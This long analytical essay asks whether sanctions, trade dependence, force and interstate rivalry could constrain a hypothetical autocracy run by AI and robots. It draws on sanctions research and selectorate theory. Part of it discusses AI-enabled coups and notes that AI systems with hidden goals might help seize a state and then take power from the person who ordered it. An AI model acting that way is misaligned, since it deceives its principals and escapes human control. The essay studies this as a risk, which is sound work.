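# Foreign pressure and interstate rivalry as limits on an automated autocracy

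## What rulers need from their people, and what an automated autocracy would not

An automated autocracy is a regime, so far hypothetical, whose ruler can police, administer, produce and fight with machines and so needs little or no cooperation from the population. Dictators until now have needed soldiers, officials, workers, taxpayers and allies, any of whom could refuse. The domestic check is the limit this need has placed on what dictators could do. If machines removed it, any remaining limits would mostly come from other states, through their sanctions and trade, their control over chips and AI models, their armies and hackers, and their rivalry with the regime. An external limit is anything other states do, or could do, that shortens a regime's life or changes its conduct at home or abroad.

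There is no automated autocracy to study. Past and present regimes provide evidence only about parts of the question, such as whether troops obey an order to shoot or whether an embargo stops a factory. Any conclusion about the whole is an inference from those parts.

### Why rulers have depended on cooperation

Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance, gave the best-known account of this dependence. His *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) names six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey and help, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the capacity to punish. All six depend on people who can withhold them. Even punishment requires police and soldiers willing to inflict it. Sharp added that a ruler who wants more detailed control needs more helpers, so a ruler who wants to watch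 everybody needs people to do the watching.

He thought that grumbling was not enough to bring down a government. Refusal has to be widespread and continue under punishment, and it needs organisations that can act independently, because a ruler can deal with isolated subjects one at a time.

In the summer of 2024, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh faced a protest movement that wanted her out of office. According to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, her government imposed curfews, authorised security forces to shoot anyone who broke them, and arrested over 10,000 people. The chain of command ran from the government through senior police officials to officers on the street, and people in parts of it carried on even when this meant gruesome acts. The EUAA cites a finding by the UN human rights office that senior police officials ordered a burning, apparently so that protesters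 would be blamed for the deaths.

The other chain, which ran through the army, failed. Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal (2024), in *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate*, reconstructed what happened from officers' accounts. The night before Hasina fled, the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, and his generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew, and he told her office. On 5 August, as crowds closed in on her residence, she left by helicopter for India, and within hours he announced an interim government. Hasina still had the legal authority to give orders and police who had killed for her, but she had lost the army when a handful of generals refused to use it against civilians.

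Something similar happened in Madagascar in October 2025. Africanews' *Madagascar* (2025) quotes a speech in which a colonel of the elite CAPSAT unit told other soldiers to refuse orders to shoot. Two days later, DW's *Madagascar* (2025) carried reports that President Andry Rajoelina had fled. CAPSAT had helped put him in power sixteen years earlier.

In both countries the officers' decision seems to have mattered more in the end than the size of the crowd. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists built a theory around this dependence on key supporters. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes the selectorate, everyone with some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters, from the winning coalition, the people whose support the ruler must keep. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote,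 but the coalition consisted of the Republican Guard and his own clan. A ruler falls when members of the coalition defect to a rival and the ruler cannot quickly replace them.

The size of the coalition also affects how a ruler governs. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) give an example in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. A leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100, and they prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, she can offer each only $10, and they prefer the public good. The switch comes at fifty supporters. A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also loyal, because a defector is unlikely to get a place in the next ruler's coalition. The chance is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate (W/S), so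 with ten places and a thousand candidates it is one in a hundred.

Both theories have critics, and some of the criticism bears on automation. *Power Tool or Dull Blade* doubts that the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts in autocracies where no working institutions govern succession, and finds their sizes hard to measure. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues themselves concede that the sizes are difficult to estimate, so the numbers are best read as illustrations of an incentive. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objected that Sharp's simple division into rulers and subjects leaves out technology and bureaucracy, where nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates. He argued that how far people can withdraw support depends partly on the technology around them. Telephones, for example, help resisters to organise, while television helps them much less.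 Robots and AI systems would have a far larger effect, since they could make the withdrawn support unnecessary.

### The claim that AI could end the dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people tolerably well largely because states need them. A government cannot do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits its police, intelligence services and armies, and the recruits can refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both limits. If AI systems also produced most of the wealth, the state could live on taxing them, much as some states already live on oil money, and would lose a reason to keep its citizens educated, productive and content.

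This could happen without anyone planning it. Governments that keep people in these jobs may fall behind rivals that automate them, and software, if the ruler can control it, does not build its own power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, citizens may be safe and well served, and may even vote, but their wishes have little effect. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to keep basic freedoms. An automated autocracy could lead to either, so the loss of the domestic check does not by itself mean that citizens will live in misery.

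*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a few people could seize a state. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could come to command an AI workforce loyal to that one person. After seizing power, the new ruler could replace even the human allies who had helped.

In the selectorate model, W would then fall towards zero. A leader in the model loses power only when fewer than W members of her coalition stand by her, which cannot happen when W is zero. She could keep the whole $1,000, and nobody could remove her by defecting. This applies the model well beyond the regimes it was meant to describe, and it assumes that the machines stay loyal. Forethought acknowledges that AI systems with hidden goals might help a coup succeed and then take power from the person who ordered it. Even if that did not happen, the engineers who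 can alter the machines might become a new, very small coalition.

Of the automation such an autocracy would need, mostly surveillance has been demonstrated. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, report that China's cameras, movement tracking and automated censorship have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, above all in Xinjiang, and that China sells such systems abroad. But control in China also rests on neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations, all staffed by people. Recorded incidents of dissent have kept rising, and in 2022 protests against the pandemic lockdowns grew into direct criticism of the national leadership. The rising count is weak evidence that surveillance fails, because, as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how many protests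 there would have been without it. The stronger evidence is that China, the state that has gone furthest in digital control, has not used it to do without human helpers.

Everything beyond that is a forecast. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all the risk factors it identified required AI much more advanced than existed then, and that full automation "won't happen overnight". It noted wide disagreement about whether and when AI would surpass human experts, though many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. It also expected governments to face pressure to deploy systems that obey the law and not just the leader. AI has improved a lot since, but no government has handed its police, army and civil service over to machines.

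Automation would come in degrees, and the domestic check would presumably weaken by degrees too:

- Machines watch and people act on what the machines find. Arrests and shootings still need willing officers. China is roughly here.
- Machines supply enough force to protect the ruler, while people still fill most of the army, the offices and the workplaces. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. The same arithmetic could favour a ruler on the defensive. Hasina might have survived 5 August with a modest robot guard, though she would still have had to govern a country in revolt on 6 August.
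- Machines police, fight and administer, but people still grow the food and run the factories. A strike would still cost the ruler something, but the strikers could no longer hope to win over the men sent to break it. Sharp held that rulers need more than grudging compliance and cannot get enough of it by force. Whether that holds against tireless automated enforcement is an open question, and a good deal turns on it.
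- Machines do nearly all of the producing as well, and the ruler needs at most a few technicians.

The last of these fully meets the definition of an automated autocracy, and the one before it does so only in part. An argument about foreign pressure can hold for a regime that still needs its miners but not for one that does not.

### Three things foreign pressure might change

Forethought lists three fears about what would follow an AI-enabled coup: its leaders could stay in power indefinitely, a country far ahead in AI could come to dominate all the others, and a ruler who doesn't depend on human helpers could commit atrocities. Foreign pressure or rivalry might reduce one of these dangers but leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

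Foreign pressure can affect how an automated autocracy behaves abroad, how long it lasts, and how it treats its people, and much of the disagreement on this subject comes from confusing these effects. A neighbour with nuclear weapons might deter the regime from invading for a century without getting a single prisoner released. A trade agreement might secure good behaviour abroad but prolong the regime's life by funding it. An embargo could shorten its life but impoverish the population in the meantime. Someone who says that rival powers would contain such a regime within its borders and someone who replies that they would do nothing for the people inside may both be right. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes are less secure when they have outside rivals, but this does not by itself imply that such regimes would treat their people better.

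The domestic check tends to limit both how a regime treats its people and how long it lasts. When Bangladeshi generals refused to have civilians shot, they limited what the regime could do to its people and also ended it. Soldiers come from the population and have relatives in it, a tie that foreign governments lack. Those governments have strong reasons to care how a regime treats them, weaker reasons to care how long it lasts, and still weaker reasons to care how it treats its prisoners. So a foreign substitute for the domestic check, if there is one, would probably protect foreigners better than it protected the regime's own people.

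### Four routes, and what to ask of each

Foreign pressure can reach a ruler in four ways, and a single policy may use several at once. A ban on chip sales, for instance, might both leave a regime short of computing power and anger its generals.

Foreign pressure through domestic actors works by changing what people inside the country are willing to do. Sanctions reduce the money a ruler has to pay supporters, or foreign governments offer officers a safe exit, and eventually someone refuses, defects or rebels. If the ruler no longer needs those people, does any of this pressure still have an effect?

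Foreign pressure can cut off supplies the state itself uses, such as fuel, spare parts, chips, AI models and foreign money. This can weaken a regime even if nobody disobeys it, since a drone without a replacement battery can't fly. Such pressure could in principle still work after a ruler no longer needs his people's cooperation, and automation might even strengthen it by adding to the things he must buy. Its effect depends on what the regime cannot make for itself, how quickly a shortage would hurt, and whether the supplier would want to use its power.

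Force, which includes threats, invasion, raids and sabotage, has often depended on local people too. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of why democracies arose and what automation might do to them, cites Libya, where civilians owned about 15 guns per 100 people and it still took NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. NATO in turn relied on rebels to take the ground. It is unclear what outside force can achieve against a regime whose army does not desert, in a country where the population can give an invader little help.

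Long-run competition between states is the slowest and least deliberate form of foreign pressure. On von Knebel's reading of the literature, rulers who faced foreign enemies conceded political rights to get mass armies and war taxes, and fear of revolt was probably not the main reason they shared power. This is why most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Industry's need for educated workers also encouraged rulers to share power. Foreign rivalry thus improved life at home, but only because a state's strength depended on its people. Once machines can fight and work, Kulveit and colleagues expect the same rivalry to push governments to replace people faster. If they are right, it is unclear whether competition would still give rulers any reason to treat people well when they add nothing to the state's strength.

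## How sanctions reach a ruler, and which steps automation removes

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments impose to change another government's behaviour or to weaken it. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) uses the Global Sanctions Data Base, which covers 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. About 600 sanctions programmes were in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier, and 27 per cent of world trade was under some sanction. The United States alone had sanctions on 113 countries. By far the most common stated aim is to defend human rights, so an automated autocracy that mistreated its people would probably attract sanctions. Whether they would work depends on how losing trade leads a government to change its conduct, and on who has to act for that to happen.

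### From lost trade to a concession or a fall

*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) describes two ways sanctions can coerce a government. The government may decide that the dispute is not worth the economic damage, or impoverished citizens may press it to concede or overthrow it and install one that will. Selectorate theory suggests that the regime's own supporters matter at least as much as the public, since a poorer ruler has less money to pay them. Unpaid police and soldiers may also stop reporting for duty.

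| Link in the chain | Who has to act | What automation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Other states cut trade or finance | Foreign governments and banks, plus third countries that decline to take over the trade | Nothing |
| The country's income falls | Nobody, though firms and officials can soften the fall by finding substitutes | Little |
| The state's revenue falls | Nobody, though officials can raise other taxes | Depends on whether the state lives on exports or on what its machines make at home |
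| Citizens protest or strike | A large part of the population | People can still protest, but machines can disperse them and do their jobs |
| Supporters defect to a rival | Officers, officials, rich families | Few or no supporters remain who could defect |
| Soldiers and police stop obeying | The men with the guns | Machines need power and parts, and draw no wages |
| The ruler concedes | The ruler alone | Nothing |
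| The ruler falls | Somebody able to remove him | Probably only a foreign army, or whoever controls the machines |

Sanctions that cut a ruler's revenue can bring him down only through people who could withhold their support. If automation lets him do without those people, sanctions would still make him poorer, and he could still decide that a dispute was costing him too much, but they would put little other pressure on him.

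Pape also describes economic warfare, a kind of pressure that bypasses the chain. It aims to reduce what an enemy can produce, above all weapons, rather than to coerce it into a concession through hardship. The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War had both aims. It helped defeat the German army, but it did not produce popular pressure that made the government surrender. Economic warfare doesn't need anyone in the target country to rebel, so in principle it would also work on an automated autocracy. Most research on sanctions, however, concerns coercion.

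### An illustrative budget

A hypothetical autocrat has a revenue of 100. He spends 60 on the payroll that keeps soldiers, police and officials loyal, and 40 on everything else, from schools to palaces. If sanctions cost him 30, he can cut the 40 to 10 and leave the payroll alone. The cuts then fall on the population rather than on the people who could remove him. If sanctions cost him 50, he has only 50 left for a payroll of 60, so he can't pay everyone whose loyalty he needs, and the regime breaks. The most it can lose is 40 per cent of its revenue. In general, this limit is 1 − C/R, where R is revenue before sanctions and C is what the ruler must spend to stay in power.

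Now suppose machines do the work of the soldiers, police and officials, and their upkeep costs 10. The regime then survives any loss below 90 per cent.

Real sanctions have come nowhere near that. Iraq, the most extreme case in Pape's account, lost 48 per cent of its national product for over five years. The next largest loss he lists is 15.2 per cent, for Biafra, the region that tried to secede from Nigeria in 1967. A government's revenue can fall faster than national output, especially if it depends on oil, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the gap is still wide.

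A loss as large as Iraq's would also have broken the human-run regime in the example, yet Saddam Hussein stayed in power. The payroll needed for loyalty is evidently not fixed, and selectorate theory suggests why. Suppose the ruler has ten key supporters, and sanctions have cut what he can share among them from 100 to 50, so that each receives 5 instead of 10. A rival who could get the sanctions lifted might promise 10 again. But if the rival can fill the ten places from a thousand candidates, a supporter who defects has only a 1% chance of getting one, so the promise is worth 0.1 to him and he stays. Sanctions should therefore work best on a ruler whose supporters are hard to replace, and automation makes almost every supporter replaceable.

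The 90 per cent figure holds only if machines are cheap and the regime can keep them running without foreign help. Nobody knows what an automated police force and army would cost. If upkeep came to 40, the breaking point would be a 60 per cent loss, and if it came to 60, the machines would give no more protection than the men did. A regime halfway through the change could be more fragile than before. It would be paying 10 for the machines and still paying 60 for people, because it didn't yet trust the machines enough to dismiss anyone, and a loss of just over 30 per cent would leave it short.

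Sanctions can also raise the cost of upkeep. Trade bans usually make critical imports more expensive without stopping them, as Oechslin (2013) points out in *Targeting Autocrats*, because smugglers and states outside the coalition keep selling. Suppose 4 of the 10 units of upkeep go on foreign parts. If those parts triple in price, upkeep rises from 10 to 18, and the regime still survives any loss up to 82 per cent.

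But a foreign supplier wants to be paid in foreign money. If the regime earns 20 a year abroad and the parts for its machines now cost 12, losing more than 40 per cent of those earnings leaves it short, however much it can tax at home. If nobody will sell the parts at any price, money doesn't help. With a fifth of its police machines wearing out every year and no replacements, about half would be left after three years.

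Russia offers some evidence on how far a state under sanctions can make its machines without imports. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia Sanctions Database*, Russia's oil and gas revenue fell by 22 per cent in the first eleven months of 2025, while its military industry kept growing. Moscow claims to have brought nearly 90 per cent of drone manufacturing and assembly inside the country, but it has an interest in making that claim, and a drone assembled at home can still contain chips made elsewhere. Chips are a harder problem for an automated state than motors and airframes.

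### How often sanctions have worked

The most widely used count of successful sanctions comes from the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Their 1990 edition covered 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 as successes, a rate they reported as 34 per cent. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) extended the collection to 174 case studies.

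Pape went through the 40 successes again with a stricter test. The target had to concede a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them had to come first, and no other explanation could be more credible. On his reading:

- force decided 18 of the cases
- the target made no meaningful concession in 8
- 6 were ordinary commercial disputes
- 3 were impossible to call
- 5 were successes

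After he removed commercial disputes, wartime blockades and double entries from the full list, 85 cases remained, of which five, or about 6 per cent, were successes. These were mostly small. The Soviet Union released six British nationals accused of spying, El Salvador agreed to keep three murderers in prison, Canada decided not to move an embassy, South Korea gave up a nuclear reprocessing plant and Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China.

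In a regression, he also found no significant relationship between the target's economic loss and its willingness to concede. If hardship is this weakly linked to concession in states that still depend on their people, the budget example overstates how well sanctions work, even before accounting for automation.

Not everyone accepts the recount. Elliott defended the original study in the same journal, in an exchange that includes *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the original data with a different statistical method and found problems serious enough to affect the policy advice drawn from it. David Baldwin, another political scientist, considers whether the two camps are talking about different things, and Pape quotes him as counting sanctions a partial success if they merely hurt the target. Pape's rule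 seems harsh in some cases. White-ruled Rhodesia gave way in 1979 after fourteen years of sanctions and a guerrilla war, and Pape gives the guerrillas all the credit because the economy held up for the first ten years. But it is difficult to believe that the sanctions made no difference to a government that was running out of money for a war.

For an automated autocracy, the cases that matter most are those in which the sanctioning state wanted to bring a government down. Hufbauer and his colleagues counted 11 successes in 21 attempts, their best result for any goal. In Pape's recount none of the 11 survives as a clear success for sanctions:

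- Foreign-sponsored coups removed the governments of Iran, Laos, Brazil, South Vietnam and Chile.
- Guerrillas beat the government of Nicaragua and forced Rhodesia's to negotiate.
- A Tanzanian invasion drove out Idi Amin of Uganda, and the threat of an American one drove the Trujillo family out of the Dominican Republic.
- The Finnish case was a trade dispute.
- In Lesotho, South African sanctions and South African commandos arrived together.

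However much credit sanctions deserve, most of these governments fell to their own officers or to armed men from their own population. In South Vietnam, American officials told the plotting generals that the United States would not stand in their way and would support the new regime. Foreign officials could not give a robot battalion that kind of encouragement. Only the two cases decided by a foreign army would have ended the same way against a ruler with machines, and only if that army could beat the machines.

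Oechslin, using the 2007 edition, looked only at attempts to replace autocracies with democracies. He found 57 between 1914 and 2000, of which 12 (21 per cent) were at least partly successful. In 37 cases the sanctioning states gave up after an average of six years without even partial success. Sanctions with other aims were at least partly successful in 36 per cent of cases.

Researchers have also studied whether sanctions shorten a leader's time in office, whatever their stated aim. Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, followed many countries over time and found that leaders under economic pressure were more likely to lose power. Licht (2015) doubted the size of the effect, because leaders who attract sanctions may already be in more danger of losing power than those who don't. After allowing for this and using better data on how leaders lost office,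 she found a considerably smaller effect and concluded that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets.

Marinov argues that sanctions can coerce a leader only if they threaten his hold on power. This implies that they cannot coerce a ruler whose hold on power depends on nobody, which is probably a little too strong. A ruler may concede because he would rather have the money than win the argument, as seems to have happened in the disputes over prisoners. But the theory does suggest that a ruler who depends on nobody would concede only things he cared little about.

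Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright (2010) found that the effect of sanctions on a ruler's survival depends on the type of regime. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, explain that monarchies and personalist regimes, in which one man dominates party and army, are more vulnerable than military or single-party regimes because they have tended to rely more on foreign money. An automated autocracy would look personalist, since one man would be in charge. But personalist rulers suffer from losing foreign money because they use it to buy support, and a ruler with machines would need to buy little support. He would share their vulnerability only to the extent that his machines also needed foreign money.

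The more recent research mostly concerns the start of the chain, which automation doesn't change. *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) estimates that trade between Russia and India, China and Turkey became cheaper, which may have offset the Western sanctions or even left Russia better off. An automated autocracy with one large, willing trading partner could offset sanctions in the same way. Sabatini and Isard (2025) report that governments and businesses struggle to coordinate enforcement when many jurisdictions impose different sanctions, which makes the sanctions less likely to succeed.

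Economists and political scientists have also come closer to agreeing on what sanctions can do. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to expect sanctions to force a withdrawal within a year, while many political scientists expected them to achieve nothing. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, scholars agreed almost universally that sanctions would do serious economic harm but would not get Russia to leave.

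### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 for invading Kuwait. They covered nearly all trade but exempted food, medicine and health equipment. In December, Hufbauer and Schott told the US Congress that the sanctions would probably make Saddam Hussein retreat, though it might take one to two years. The United States and its allies went to war instead and drove his army out of Kuwait. The sanctions stayed in place for another twelve years, according to Oechslin to weaken Iraq's military and replace the regime. They probably achieved the first aim but not the second, and a US-led invasion removed the regime in 2003.

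At first, the sanctions on Iraq worked as their designers intended. Trade collapsed and the economy shrank by half. In August 1991 the Security Council offered to let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods, but the government did not accept until 1996.

Oechslin collects reports that Iraq's regime did not try to repair war damage or keep basic services running in large parts of the country. It also imposed its own embargo, on top of the international one, on three northern provinces with about 3.1 million people. The northern economy collapsed, and rival Kurdish factions, who might have fought Baghdad, fought each other for years. Elsewhere, according to a 2003 newspaper report, the government had more than enough medicine for the political elite and kept it from ordinary people. Hans von Sponeck, who had coordinated the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq, called local repression and international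 sanctions "brothers-in-arms" in punishing the population.

At this point the sanctions were supposed to turn Iraqis against their government, but they didn't. A diplomat told the *New York Times* in 1998 that outside the military only the middle class could have formed an opposition, and that it had been "totally destroyed". People who had once been comfortable worked two or three jobs, and many families still could not survive without the government's food rations. That left them little time to organise and a strong reason not to offend the people who handed out the food. Pape adds that even an unpopular regime can give its supporters and security services a disproportionate share of whatever is left. Biersteker and van Bergeijk cite Iraq in the 1990s as a case where sanctions strengthened authoritarian rule.

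So the population suffered and Saddam stayed in power, even though his regime had no automation and had to feed a great many armed men. The steps that automation would remove had already failed. This weakens the case that automation would make a dramatic difference, since a capable dictator could block those steps without robots. But Saddam had to keep his guards well paid and his middle class exhausted, and he had to watch both, while a ruler with machines would be spared that work and expense.

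### Why a ruler might add to the hardship

Oechslin built a mathematical model to explain why a ruler under sanctions would make his own country poorer. Citizens earn A × G, where A is the productivity of their firms and G is the supply of public goods such as roads and courts. Sanctions reduce A by making foreign inputs more expensive. The ruler lives on the taxes. A revolt always succeeds and brings democracy and an end to sanctions from the next period on, but it destroys a fixed amount of public goods, χ (chi), while it lasts.

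The fixed amount is what makes sabotage pay. Suppose a revolt destroys 60 units. If the ruler was supplying 100, citizens lose 60 per cent of their income during the revolt. If he was supplying only 80, they lose 75 per cent. People who are already close to the edge can't afford the disruption. In the model, citizens refrain from revolt as long as

β [V(D) − V(R)] ≤ ln( X / (X − χ) )

where V(D) and V(R) are the values they place on a future in democracy and a future under the ruler, β is the weight they give to the future, and X is the supply of public goods before any revolt. In the example the right-hand side rises from 0.92 to 1.39 when X falls from 100 to 80. The cut also makes life under the ruler worse, which raises the left-hand side, but under Oechslin's assumptions the right-hand side rises by more. Sanctions make democracy more attractive by comparison, so the ruler answers with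 a cut in public goods, and the country becomes poorer twice over.

The evidence for this is mainly individual cases. Besides Iraq, Oechslin describes Haiti, where soldiers overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. Under the sanctions that followed, economic activity shrank by about 10 per cent a year, while the new rulers destroyed farm infrastructure, impounded medicines and abandoned vaccination programmes. An American military operation ended their rule in 1994. He also cites Escribà-Folch and Wright's finding that personalist rulers usually respond to foreign pressure by cutting productive public spending sharply. Neither the cases nor the finding proves the motive. Haiti's officers may have been greedy and incompetent, and any ruler with the budget described earlier would cut schools before soldiers.

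Oechslin's model doesn't cover an automated autocracy, which would remove its assumptions that the ruler profits from his people's productivity and fears their rebellion. In the model, he impoverishes them only because of that fear. A ruler who neither taxed nor feared his people would have no reason either to keep them too poor to rebel or to build them roads. If sanctions reduced his revenue, he could drop spending on the population first, and drop all of it without risk.

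Something similar may be true of repression. *How Targeted Sanctions Can Make Human Rights Worse*, a summary of research on Africa between 1992 and 2008, cites Dursun Peksen (2009) among those who found that economic sanctions harm human rights. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) describes one reason foreign pressure can have this effect, though he studies pressure to open an economy rather than sanctions. He explains that opening the economy empowers outsiders, such as a new business class, and frightens the party officials and officers around the ruler. If those insiders are strong enough to threaten a coup, the ruler reassures them by cracking down on the opposition. About half of all autocracies that opened their economies became more repressive. Kaire expects the same in Cuba, where the party and army have gained power at the leader's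 expense, if Washington keeps pressing for reform.

In Kaire's account, a ruler with weak insiders doesn't need to make this concession, and an automated autocracy would have the weakest insiders of all. Foreign pressure might then provoke less additional repression than it does now, but the same ruler could repress as much as he liked without anyone's help. Kaire sees an early version of this shift in China, where artificial intelligence may be producing a new elite that owes its success to Xi Jinping and could give him more freedom in dealing with the old elite.

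### Freezing the ruler's own assets

Governments learned from Iraq to avoid complete trade bans. Such bans now affect less than a tenth of one per cent of pairs of countries, and about 80 per cent of sanctions regimes don't restrict trade at all, according to Felbermayr and colleagues. Financial sanctions and travel bans, many aimed at named people, have taken their place. A defender of sanctions could say that this solves the problem, because a ruler feels it himself when a foreign bank freezes his account, and nobody has to revolt.

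The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, has tested how well targeted sanctions work when the UN imposes them. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* describes its database, which divided the cases into 56 episodes with more than 280 variables each and recorded whether the aim was to coerce the target, constrain what it could do, or send a signal. Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018) have since published the data in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)*. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that targeted sanctions succeeded in coercing 10 per cent of the time, and in constraining or signalling 27 per cent of the time. UN sanctions bind every member state, so these results are for measures with unusually broad backing.

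The difference between 10 and 27 per cent matters here because coercion and constraint work differently. Coercion works only if the target changes his mind, often because people around him want him to. Constraint only requires that money or goods stop arriving, as when a rebel group can no longer pay for weapons. Sanctions that constrain would therefore remain far more effective against an automated autocracy than sanctions that coerce, provided there was something it had to buy.

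An asset freeze would probably hurt the ruler of an automated autocracy less than it hurts a dictator today. Dictators keep money abroad partly in case they lose power and partly to look after their relatives and allies. A ruler who controls an automated economy can live off the whole country, has fewer allies to look after and expects to stay in power. He would still lose his shopping trips abroad, but few rulers have made important concessions to keep such luxuries.

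Freezing a ruler's assets can also make him less willing to leave. In Oechslin's model, the ruler leaves voluntarily when some country will take him and he could live better in exile than on what the sanctions have left him. This requires no rebellion or mutiny, so it would still be possible in an automated autocracy. But exile is attractive only if he can take his money with him, and the threat of prosecution also makes it less appealing. Kaire expected rulers under pressure to become especially repressive if they also faced international prosecution, since they would do more to stay in power. Biersteker and van Bergeijk likewise find that officials who may fear for their lives if they comply tend to risk holding out.

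Offering to release the money when the ruler leaves would avoid the problem, but it would let him keep what he stole. The threat of sanctions reportedly helped persuade Ali Abdullah Saleh, Yemen's president, to step down in 2012. But by then mass protests and army defections had badly weakened him, and a ruler in an automated autocracy would have faced neither.

Governments must also be willing to use these instruments. In *Sanctions at a Crossroads as U.S. Misuse Continues*, Bartos reports that new sanctions on individuals for human rights abuses and corruption have declined, and that the United States is using Global Magnitsky, its main programme for such sanctions, less than ever. She accuses the Trump administration of using targeted sanctions to benefit its allies.

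If an automated regime still had a handful of engineers who could alter its machines, they would be better targets for foreign pressure than the ruler. They would be the only people whose support the regime needed, and one defection might achieve what mass protests could not. Foreign governments would have to choose sanctions carefully, because freezing an engineer's savings abroad and denying them a visa would give them a strong reason to stay loyal.

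## Trade, energy and food as sources of foreign leverage

Even a ruler who no longer has to buy loyalty must import whatever his machines need and his country cannot make, and foreign suppliers could stop selling it. The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of the power this creates.

### Hirschman's account of dependence

Hirschman had in mind Nazi Germany, which in the 1930s steered its trade towards smaller, less industrialised countries that it could entangle in its own economy, as an essay in American Affairs recounts. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for one or two per cent of Germany's. Ending the trade would therefore have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany. Hirschman called the resulting power the influence effect. According to the economic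 historian Barry Eichengreen, other economists almost ignored Hirschman's book when it appeared and have only recently returned to it.

Hirschman argued that a country's influence over a trading partner grows with how much the partner gains from the trade and how long and painful replacing it would be. He added that merchants, farmers and factory owners who live off the trade lobby for good relations with the country that could end it. An automated autocracy would have few such people, and its ruler would not need the support of any of them, so this lobby would disappear. The autocracy would still gain from the trade and would still have difficulty replacing it.

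Suppose two countries each import 100 units of fuel a year. Country A buys 20 from each of five suppliers, and if one stops selling, the other four can make up three quarters of the loss, leaving A 5 units short. Country B buys all 100 through a pipeline from one neighbour and could bring in only 30 by ship, so if the neighbour cuts off supply, B is 70 units short. Their total imports are identical, but B's neighbour can cause a shortage fourteen times as large as any of A's suppliers can. With 140 units in storage, B could cover the gap for two years, and if it could build a larger port in that time, the neighbour's threat would give it little leverage.

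The neighbour also loses a customer. If it can easily sell its fuel elsewhere but B can't easily buy elsewhere, B would lose much more than the neighbour if the trade ended. This is called asymmetric dependence.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, tried to measure how common this is. They took a table of what industries in 80 economies buy from one another and simulated cutting the trade between every pair of countries, 3,160 cuts in all. In their model, buyers and sellers look for replacements among the partners they already have, 30 per cent of the displaced trade finds none, and a factory short of one input produces less and passes the shortage on. For each cut they calculated the share of economic activity that each side would lose. They then scored the imbalance as

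(a − b) / (a + b)

where a and b are the two losses. A score of 0 means that both sides suffer equally, and 1 means that only one side suffers. Canada would lose 9.3 per cent of its activity if its trade with the United States ended, and the United States would lose 1.0 per cent, which gives 0.80. Belarus would lose over a tenth of its activity without Russia. In the median pair, one side loses more than four times as much as the other, and only about one pair in seven is close to balanced.

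The model also ranks the United States above China, which would lose 1.4 per cent of its activity while the United States would lose 0.6 per cent. Yet China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The model could easily miss this kind of leverage because it sorts production into fifty industries and treats everything within an industry as interchangeable, so a shortage of one metal hardly shows up. It also measures the loss to a whole country, and a dictator may not mind the part that falls on households.

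### What an automated regime would have to import

Suppose a dictatorship spends 50 a year on imports: 20 on food, 10 on consumer goods and medicine, 10 on fuel, and 10 on minerals, machinery and spare parts. The ruler then automates his police, his army and most production, and stops caring what the population eats. Food falls to 2 and consumer goods and medicine to 1, while fuel rises to 15 and minerals, machinery and parts to 20. Total imports fall from 50 to 38, but spending on the fuel, minerals, machinery and parts that keep the regime armed and running rises from 20 to 35. Foreign governments would have lost most of the leverage that came from supplying the population, and gained some from supplying what the machines need.

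These numbers are invented, and a country with a large machine industry of its own might import less of everything. Few countries have one.

| Import | Could the country make it? | Could the ruler store it? |
|---|---|---|
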